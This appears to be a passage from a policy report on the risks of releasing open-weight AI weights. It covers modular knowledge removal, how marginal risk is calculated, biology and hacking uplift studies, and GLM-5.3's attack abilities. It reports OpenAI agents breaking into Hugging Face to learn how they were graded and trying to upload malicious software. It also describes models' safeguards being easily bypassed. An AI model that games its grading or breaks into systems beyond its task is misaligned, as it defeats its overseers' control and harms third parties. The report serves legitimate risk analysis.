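Filtering gives everyone the same model, including a vaccine laboratory with a good reason to study viruses. A developer that wanted to offer the laboratory a more knowledgeable version would have to train a second model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from one training run. The company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic, and Amodei mentioned it in his July statement as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

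Their method, called GRAM, adds small groups of weights, or modules, to each layer of a model. Each module belongs to one sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the text. The computer always updates the virology module afterwards, but updates the general weights only some of the time. Most knowledge of virology should therefore collect in the module. With four subjects, the calculation in each layer is:

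output = core(x) + m₁A₁(x) + m₂A₂(x) + m₃A₃(x) + m₄A₄(x)

Here x is the set of numbers entering the layer, core is the general part, and each A is a module. Each m is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if the developer removes it. With four modules, one round of training therefore gives 2⁴, or 16, possible models. A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved laboratories. Switching the module off would not be enough, because users could switch it back on.

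Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicted text on a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 matches the same model halfway through training. In a first test on children's stories, removing one topic's module lowered the score on that topic to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen such stories. Both scores are well above zero because a model that knows English can predict much of a story on any topic. The score on the other stories was 0.94, so general ability fell only slightly.

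The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights and covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which stood in for specialized code. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering and barely affected general performance. When half the training data had no subject labels, removing a module worked better, with a score of 0.60 on removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). That could matter in practice, since no developer can label billions of documents perfectly.

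The researchers also mostly failed to restore the removed knowledge, but they used only about half a million tokens. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents an attacker with limited resources, and that they would expect a stronger one to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model. Their main experiments did not test whether a user could get around the removal by supplying the missing information. Removing a module has much the same effect as filtering, so it is probably just as vulnerable to this.

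They repeated the experiment with models of up to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further removal left it behind an ordinary model of the same size, which is encouraging. But the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues noted in a summary of the work. An attacker cares about what the model can do, and a very large model with its module removed might still be better at those subjects than a small complete one.

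Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

Filtering suits biology because dangerous facts about viruses appear in a fairly small share of documents, and a model can write letters or fix software without them. It works less well for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not habits such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent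 harassment, one of the more ordinary harms of open models.

Hacking skills are even harder to separate out, because they overlap heavily with skills that programmers want. A model that can find flaws to repair already has much of the ability needed to find flaws to exploit. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

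In the cybersecurity part of GRAM's test, the module learned from security research papers, while ordinary computer code stayed in the general training data. A model might therefore forget the papers and still find flaws because it understands code. The test would not detect this, because the researchers measured only how well the model predicted security papers and didn't ask it to break into anything. Developers now also improve models by having them practice programming tasks, and deleting documents can't remove an ability gained through practice.

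### Whether better safeguards would satisfy either side

If a developer could reliably remove knowledge of biological weapons from a leading open-weight model, Greenblatt's estimate of about 100,000 extra deaths a year would be much lower. If removal prevented nine in ten of those deaths, about 10,000 would remain, and safety researchers could still study almost everything else in the model.

Filtering out virology knowledge would do less for people who mainly fear hacking or loss of control. A model without that knowledge can still break into a network, and an AI system with goals of its own might not need biology to cause a disaster. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and removing one such capability leaves the others. The release would also be irreversible. If someone found a cheap way to restore the missing knowledge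 two years later, the developer couldn't repair the copies already in use. Careful filtering by one company also achieves little if another publishes an equally capable unfiltered model.

One good reason for reliability critics to welcome filtering is that anyone with the weights can check whether a model lacks the knowledge its developer says it removed. But critics would also want to know what else the developer took out, and companies seldom say. OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss. Stella Biderman, a coauthor of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. A filter that also removed ordinary medical research could make a model less reliable for doctors, who would not know why.

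Removable modules would also bring back the question of who decides on access, since a company could publish a reduced model, keep the complete one, and choose which laboratories get the missing part. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers earn greater openness by demonstrating safety through rigorous risk assessment. Both sides might accept that for biology, since few people need the most dangerous knowledge and an outside body could approve those who do. But anyone with a computer network to defend needs knowledge of hacking. If Z.ai had removed every useful attack skill from GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would probably have needed another model in July.

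## How marginal risk is calculated and where the method breaks

Researchers try to estimate the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights, which is the risk the release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already create. They make this comparison because someone who could have written a scam email by hand, or tricked a closed model into writing it, gains little from the release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, found broad agreement that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness. Under the report's definition, a release can lower a risk as well as raise it.

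People who accept this definition can still get very different answers, because they have to choose what to compare a release with and guess at numbers nobody has measured.

### Six steps, tried on seven studies

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method in 2024, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyze threats. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
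2. Find the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm would happen without open models.
3. Find the existing defenses, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Show the added risk, with evidence that open models let attackers do more than they already could, or get past those defenses.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, including whether defenders could use the same models.
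6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies against these steps, one for each kind of misuse commonly linked to open models. Of the six incomplete studies, five described the threat clearly, but none fully showed that open models added to it. For instance, a study of biological weapons warned that untrained people could obtain and create a pandemic virus, but it didn't compare this with what they could learn from the internet or analyze how well closed models' safeguards would have held up. The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues, was about computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. They established that such images were still rare on the forums where people share this material, which gives later researchers a baseline.

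Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but such a study can't show by itself that open models add risk. Their test was also hard to pass, because they applied it even to studies that hadn't compared open models with anything. Tse, Galeev and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI, write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing tools.

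Kapoor and colleagues also tried the method themselves, on software that finds security flaws, and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools first. The closed model ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both found the flaw in a piece of real code. The company running a closed model also can't easily tell whether someone looking for flaws wants to fix or exploit them.

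Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop and face-swapping programs had existed for years, but once someone had fine-tuned an open image model to depict a particular person, people with no special skill could use it. Many such models ran on a phone. The researchers thought it was too late to prevent people from getting them.

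The low rating for hacking depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defense wouldn't change dramatically. By the summer of 2026, CAISI was measuring how often GLM-5.2 could turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. Anyone who cites the 2024 rating now has to check whether those assumptions, which the sixth step at least makes explicit, still hold.

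### The formula

The six steps amount to a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the average over everything that might happen in a year, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For deliberate attacks, it is the product of four numbers: how many potential attackers there are (N), the chance that each one tries (a), the chance that an attempt succeeds (s), and the average harm from a success (D). A release can change all four. It can also help defenders, who may use the model to prevent an amount of harm, G, that would otherwise have occurred. If 1 marks the world with the release and 0 the world without it:

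marginal risk = (N₁ × a₁ × s₁ × D₁ − G) − (N₀ × a₀ × s₀ × D₀)

Suppose a new open-weight model helps people break into the computers of small medical clinics. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Without the release | With the release |
|---|---|---|
| Potential attackers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance that each one tries in a year | 10% | 12% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
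| Average harm from a success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected harm from attacks | $10 million | $36 million |
| Harm that defenders prevent with the model | None | $6 million |

The marginal risk is 36 − 6 − 10, or $20 million a year. No single factor rises by more than 60%, but together the increases multiply the harm from attacks by 3.6.

An uplift study compares how well people do at a harmful task with and without a model, and it typically measures only the success rate. If only that rate changed in the table, expected harm from attacks would rise from $10 million to $16 million, and the $6 million that defenders prevent would cancel the increase. A researcher who looked only at the success rate would therefore call the release harmless. The result is just as sensitive to how much harm defenders prevent. If they prevented $30 million instead of $6 million, the release would make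 clinics safer overall.

Researchers have begun to use real estimates in such calculations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk from several kinds of attack, including ransomware against small companies, first if attackers made no significant use of AI and then if all of them used it fully. The difference is the marginal risk of AI as a whole. To find the marginal risk of publishing weights, researchers would still have to estimate how much of that difference closed models would have caused anyway.

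*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends reporting marginal risk as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises risk by no more than 5% over the previous one. Ten developers publish models in turn, and each raises risk by 5%. Every release passes, but the total risk grows to 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times its original level. The same rule would have blocked a single release that raised risk by 63%.

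In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases in risk from open-weight models can compound into a substantial rise in total risk, even if each release looks acceptable. Tse and colleagues repeat the warning and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. Z.ai's releases would be part of that trend.

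A LessWrong post titled *marginal risk is bs* points out that developers can pass any test of this kind by adding risk at the same rate in smaller steps. If the regulator lowered the limit to 1%, developers could reach the same 63% increase with 49 releases. Limiting how much risk may rise in a year would stop a single developer from doing this, but ten companies that each add 1% a month would still add about 10% a month together.

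The risk doesn't have to compound, however. If defenders cut it by 5% after each release, for instance by repairing software, the total stays almost flat. A new model may also replace an old one. An attacker who already has a suitable model gains nothing from a second that does the same things equally well.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that this last argument depends on conditions that may not hold. It assumes that attackers know about the first model and can easily switch to it. If they know only the more famous brand, a dangerous model from that brand gives them new capabilities. The argument also assumes that attackers gain nothing from using the two models together, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because different models have different strengths.

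The argument works even less well for accidents. If a model gives bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whether or not another company's model gives the same bad advice. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model would roughly double the chance that at least one escapes.

### Choosing the baseline

Marginal risk depends on which baseline, or situation without the release, an analyst chooses. In the clinic example, expected harm with the release is $30 million a year after subtracting the defenders' gains. The $10 million baseline was for attackers who had only search engines and older software. If they could also trick closed models into helping, the baseline might be $25 million. If they already had an earlier open-weight model as well, it might be $29 million. The marginal risk is then $20 million,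 $5 million or $1 million, although the clinics suffer the same harm in all three cases.

Web search is the natural baseline for measuring how much danger AI has added. A company deciding whether to release a model's weights today has a reason to compare the model with what attackers can already use, because withholding it wouldn't take those tools away. Kapoor and colleagues want comparisons with closed models to account for how well those models' safeguards work in practice. An analyst who assumes closed models always refuse harmful requests will overstate the risk of releasing the weights of a similar model.

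A closed-model baseline can also change after an open-weight model is released. Suppose the closed companies fix their jailbreaks and the $25 million baseline falls to $12 million. The open-weight model's marginal risk then rises from $5 million to $18 million, even though the model is the same. Closed companies can fix their models after release, but an open-weight developer can't take its model back. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this difference as a reason not to compare a model only with other available models. It also warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. It especially opposes approving an open-weight release just because it is only slightly riskier than the developer's last one.

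Tse and colleagues use the best closed models as their main comparison. They want the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that surpass those models, standard testing for releases that match them, and lighter checks for releases well below them. This saves effort where a release probably adds little risk. But if the best closed models keep improving, a model of fixed ability moves into a lighter category while remaining just as useful to an attacker. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by adding separate limits on dangerous abilities, which they would set lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

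Companies have not agreed on a baseline either. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether to measure added risk against a world before modern AI or against the riskiest models already available. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 took competitors' models into account in some way. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

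An open-weight release can therefore affect more than its own users, because a closed company may cite it as a reason to protect its models less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a lower score for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify its decisions. Defenders of marginal risk can point out that other industries also use relative standards, but the European transport rule that Williams and colleagues cite requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This makes good practice the baseline, whereas an AI company may compare itself with its least careful competitor.

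### The case for a fixed baseline

The most direct response to the cumulative problem is to keep the comparison date fixed. Anthropic did this in its initial risk assessments, which compared new models with the situation in 2023, according to a 2025 report on risk thresholds by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. If a regulator capped the total increase since 2023 at 25%, four releases that each added 5% would pass, with a total of about 22%, but a fifth would fail because it would bring the total to about 28%.

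The Frontier Model Forum sees two problems with a fixed baseline. A careful developer could fall behind while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and some threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If a war leads to many more attackers, an analyst using a fixed baseline will attribute the extra harm to AI unless they adjust for it. A moving baseline avoids these problems but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". An irresponsible company can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

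A fixed baseline also treats the developers in the example unequally. The fifth developer added no more risk than any of the first four, but only the fifth has to keep its weights private. Blocking the fifth release may achieve little if the fourth model is nearly as dangerous and already public.

Regulators can use a moving baseline to estimate what one release would change and a fixed one to check whether the total risk has become too high. Reporting both would show the combined effect of the ten small steps without blaming the last developer for all of it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. For open-weight models, reducing it would depend on better defenses and on fewer or safer future releases.

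### Disasters too rare to count

Marginal risk looks most useful when disasters are rare. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers can make meaningful comparisons without knowing the absolute probabilities. For example, they don't have to wait for an attack to test whether people do better with a model than without one.

The comparison leaves out the baseline risk, which determines how much the result matters. Suppose an experiment shows that a model triples a beginner's chance of making a dangerous virus. The same result would mean an increase of two in a million if the chance was originally one in a million, or two in a thousand if it was one in a thousand. The expected harm is a thousand times greater in the second case.

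The historical record gives only a rough idea of how likely a rare attack is. If no attack of a certain kind has happened in 50 years, a standard statistical test rules out a yearly chance above about 6%, but it can't distinguish 1% from 0.01%. Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from open weights implies roughly one extra pandemic in 300 years, which is too rare for anyone to confirm or refute the estimate by waiting.

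*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate marginal risk. Researchers first estimate each part of an attack without language models, using past frequencies, case studies and expert judgment, and then estimate how much the models add. This should work better for hacking, where there are many past attacks to learn from, than for engineered pandemics. In scenarios where AI escapes human control, there is no baseline risk without AI to subtract.

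Both detailed frameworks for open models leave AI takeover out of the comparison, so they don't address the concerns of people who fear it most. Kapoor and colleagues call takeover speculative and don't consider it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that openness makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that openness increases it. They may be right, and Greenblatt even thinks openness probably lowers the risk. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

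Supporters of the method can reply that people who decide without a calculation still guess at the same probabilities without stating them. An analyst can also run the calculation with a range of values. If a release looks worthwhile even on the most pessimistic plausible numbers, or harmful even on the most optimistic ones, the missing data doesn't affect the decision. The uncertainty is a serious obstacle when the conclusion changes within the range, as it well might for a model that gives real help with biology.

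### Who has to prove what

Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies had not shown added risk, but those studies had not ruled it out either. Much of the analysis needed to assess it is still missing. Casper and colleagues likewise consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones, and someone has to decide how to handle these models in the meantime.

The signers of Nvidia's July 2026 letter wanted restrictions to be tied to demonstrated harm, while Amodei wanted tests before release. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

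Part of this dilemma can be calculated. Suppose a release is either safe, in which case it brings a benefit B, or dangerous, in which case it causes a net loss L. If p is the chance that it is dangerous, releasing it is worthwhile on average only if:

p < B ÷ (B + L)

If the possible benefit and loss are both $1 billion, release makes sense unless the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 50%. If the possible loss rises to $99 billion, a chance above 1% is enough to justify withholding the model. Someone can therefore consistently ask for firm evidence before restricting a model that might help scammers and much less evidence before restricting one that might help start a pandemic. The letter's standard suits the scam case better than the pandemic case.

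The formula doesn't justify blocking every release that someone can connect to a disaster. Anyone who can claim a probability without evidence can get any answer. The formula also covers only two choices, releasing now or never. A month of testing usually does far less harm than permanent secrecy and may show which case applies.

It is easier to decide who should test a model than who should prove it safe. Before release, only the developer has the weights or can give others access to them. Outsiders can test the model after release, but a bad result then comes too late to stop it from being released. Bengio and colleagues write that developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, including what attackers could do after removing the safeguards. Tse and colleagues also want developers to test the worst that a well-resourced attacker could get a model to do.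 Amodei and staff at a leading open-weight company therefore agree on testing before release, although they may disagree about which results should block a release.

### Benefits on the other side of the sum

The formula includes the harm that defenders prevent but no other benefits. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether to release a model, because it offers no way to weigh benefits against risks or to count what people lose when a company keeps its weights private.

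General standards for managing risk also differ on whether risk includes opportunities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares two of them. One defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's goals, which can include opportunities. The other is meant for safety and considers only the probability and severity of harm. The second is reasonable for deciding whether a bridge is strong enough, but if a government applied it to open weights, releasing any model that added any harm would look like a mistake.

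An analysis that counts benefits as well as harm should measure both against the same baseline. Supporters of a release sometimes argue that it adds little risk because attackers already have similar models. But hospitals and universities have those models too, so the release may also add little benefit. It would be inconsistent to compare the harm with last month's open-weight model and the benefits with a world that has no open-weight models.

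Some benefits are easy to price. If the model in the example saved businesses $200 million a year, that would be ten times the $20 million of added harm. Others are harder to price, such as a newspaper's freedom from a company that could cut off its service, or a safety researcher's chance to find a problem in time. The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the example, clinics would suffer the attacks while other businesses saved money.

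### Questions of fact and questions of value

Much of the dispute over open weights is about specific terms in the formula. When Esvelt says that a future model would act as an expert tutor, he is predicting a large rise in the success rate, s, and probably in the number of capable attackers, N. Someone who replies that closed models are easy to jailbreak is arguing about the baseline. The claim that defenders need models as good as the attackers' is about G. Researchers can investigate each of these claims, and any of them can turn out to be wrong.

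How much extra harm is acceptable is a question of values, and the companies have hardly answered it for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that society, not developers, should ultimately decide how to trade risks against benefits. Tse and colleagues expect people with different risk tolerances to reach different conclusions about the same model.

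People also disagree about whether adding only a little risk excuses the person who adds it. *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering an equally careless laboratory nearby doesn't make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could say that its own mine made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

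One reader of the LessWrong post worked through a case that shows how misleading it can be to count only the risk added by the last developer. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever builds it first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. Stopping only the third developer would therefore lower the risk by less than three percentage points, even though stopping all three would eliminate it.

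Marginal risk depends on which decision is under review. For a company deciding whether to publish one more model, the added risk may be tiny. For governments considering an agreement that covers every comparable release, the right comparison is with a world where none of those models comes out, and the added risk could be large. Another reader objected that nobody really defends building dangerous AI by arguing that one more project hardly matters. The reader thinks developers believe their work improves the odds of a good outcome. If so, they are claiming that their marginal risk is negative, which requires as much evidence as a claim that it is large.

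## What studies and incidents show about added harm

Researchers have looked for added harm from open weights mainly in biology, hacking and sexual images made without consent. In biology they have controlled experiments, but no publicly known mass attack to study. Hacking attacks are common, but investigators seldom know which model the attackers used. Sexual images made without consent have already hurt many people, and enough of the trade in them is public for outsiders to count parts of it.

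### What language models add in biology

The earliest experiments were small. In 2023 a team that included Esvelt let people at a hackathon question a copy of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 that no longer refused harmful requests. Some of them got nearly all the key information they would need to obtain a pandemic virus, but nobody tried the same task with only a search engine. In January 2024 the policy research institute RAND compared teams that planned biological attacks with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. OpenAI ran a similar comparison that month with 100 biology experts and students. GPT-4 improved their answers slightly, but chance could explain the improvement.

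Later models helped more, at least with written plans. For its May 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Each group had only eight to ten people, so the true ratio could be well above or below that. Opus 4 is a closed model, but Anthropic removed its safeguards for the trial, so participants used it much as they would an open-weight model without refusals.

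Someone with a good plan still has much to do to produce a working virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomized trial of whether language models help beginners with complex biology in a real laboratory. The 153 participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the first group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the second.

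The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. Exploratory analyses suggested that people with language models got further through procedures they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like.

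Reliability critics can fairly cite this trial against the claim that chatbots turn beginners into virologists. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if the models had doubled the number who finished, from 5 to 10, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

Language models made a much bigger difference when all the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people without a science or technical background on written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with such a background on programming tasks. None were trained in biology. Participants with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed this comparison. The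 models alone often did better than beginners using them, so the participants weren't getting all the help the models could give.

The two 2026 studies are consistent with each other if language models supply knowledge much more easily than manual skill. That would support the skeptics' reply to Esvelt that a tutor isn't enough, but only for attackers who have to do the laboratory work themselves. People with laboratory training but no specialist knowledge of viruses might gain more than the beginners did, and neither study tested them.

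Neither study separated the effect of open-weight models from that of closed ones. They measure how much language models help beyond what the internet already provides, and public weights may account for little or much of that help. About 90% of participants in the computer-based study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If that is typical, attackers can already get much of this help from closed models. But it may become harder to get. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

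### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied what harm the open-weight model might add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They trained it to use web browsing on tasks related to creating a biological threat, and to solve puzzles from security competitions. They then compared the altered model with closed models and other open-weight models.

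The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. gpt-oss might "marginally increase" what was possible in biology compared with existing open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

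*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed comparably, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

A supporter of release could say that gpt-oss gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from o3 or R1. A critic could answer that o3 was only four months old, and that people could now get nearly the same knowledge without a company monitoring their questions. The scores are consistent with both arguments, which differ over how much o3's safeguards and monitoring had held attackers back. The test did not measure that.

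The test also had no human participants, so it shows what information the model could provide, not what a person could do with it. The laboratory trial is a reason not to treat the two as the same. The result applies only to gpt-oss, which is much weaker than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so a developer can't use it to show that releasing a stronger model is safe.

### What GLM-5.3 can do, and what attackers have done

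Anthropic's September 2026 report on GLM-5.3 makes a much stronger claim about hacking, that the model's release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious people, though it acknowledges that defenders could benefit too. In April, Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, and had offered it only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind and that its safeguards were easy to get past.

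Testers other than Anthropic, which sells a competing product, also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI, which twelve days earlier had called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In October the security research firm Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed 3 at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model, although GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

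A reassuring test of one open-weight model can go out of date within a month or two, because capability can change quickly between releases. In July, US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 hacking tasks, and it did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The top closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved that outcome on an average of 20 tasks. Only weeks later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws through practice, Axios reported.

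All these results come from tests, and the first evidence about real attackers was forum discussion. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. These discussions show interest, but they don't show that anyone carried out an attack.

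Better evidence came on November 24, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the attackers combined software built for testing an organization's own defenses with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell unauthorized access to paid AI services. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of a system.

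The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also said that AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This fits Lambert's prediction that an open-weight Mythos would speed up existing trouble more than create a new kind. But a criminal who can attack a thousand organizations for what it used to cost to attack ten will do more damage, even with familiar methods.

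The security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups of attackers that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike said that older open-weight models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many of them. Good supporting software can make up for a weaker model by keeping track of past attempts and choosing when to ask a person for help. Tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss may therefore underestimate what attackers could do, because a developer can test a model only with the supporting software available at release, and attackers can add better software to the same weights later.

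Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and gave the AI only rudimentary instructions, and the AI found a way in within 90 minutes. The attack shows how little skill such an operation may now require, but it can't count as evidence about open weights because Johnson's article doesn't name the model.

### How many attacks depend on open weights

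Nobody has published a figure for the share of AI-assisted attacks that use open-weight models, so it could be small or very large. The NCSC named open models and resold access together but did not say how common either was.

Investigators would have trouble measuring this added harm. The victim of an attack can usually see what the intruder did on the network, but not which model suggested it. Closed companies can search their own records, and some publish what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine leaves no such records with its developer, Z.ai. A count of publicly identified cases will therefore tend to overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models.

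Even a reliable share of attacks traced to open-weight models would not show how many attacks open weights added, because some attackers might have used another model instead. Suppose investigators traced 60 of 100 attacks to open-weight models and 40 to resold access. Open weights added 15 attacks if 45 of the 60 attackers would otherwise have bought resold access, and all 60 if none would have. The NCSC's wording suggests that some attackers treat the two as substitutes, which makes the lower number more plausible. But a company with closed models can find and shut down resold accounts, so resold access may not remain a substitute.

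The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks the difference is already large. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that fear of being watched limited attackers' use of the best closed models, even when they had access. A hacker who sends every step of an operation to an American company risks losing the account and leaving evidence for the police. GLM-5.2 removed that worry because people could run a capable model privately. His account of why attackers would prefer open weights is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about their incentives, not a count of attacks.

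Some of the best-documented AI intrusions of 2026 involved closed models and no criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, trying to learn how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software. The public knows a lot about these incidents partly because a company was responsible for the agents and could investigate. The incidents are evidence that closed models can also cause harm, but not that open-weight models cause less.

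### What defenders have gained

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity. These figures come from the company's own announcement promoting the model. A flaw also stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

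A closed model has done the same work on a larger scale. Anthropic says defenders in its Glasswing program used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The two totals may not use the same standards, so the ratio between them means little. But defenders can find large numbers of flaws without public weights if the developer gives them access to the model. Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners at first.

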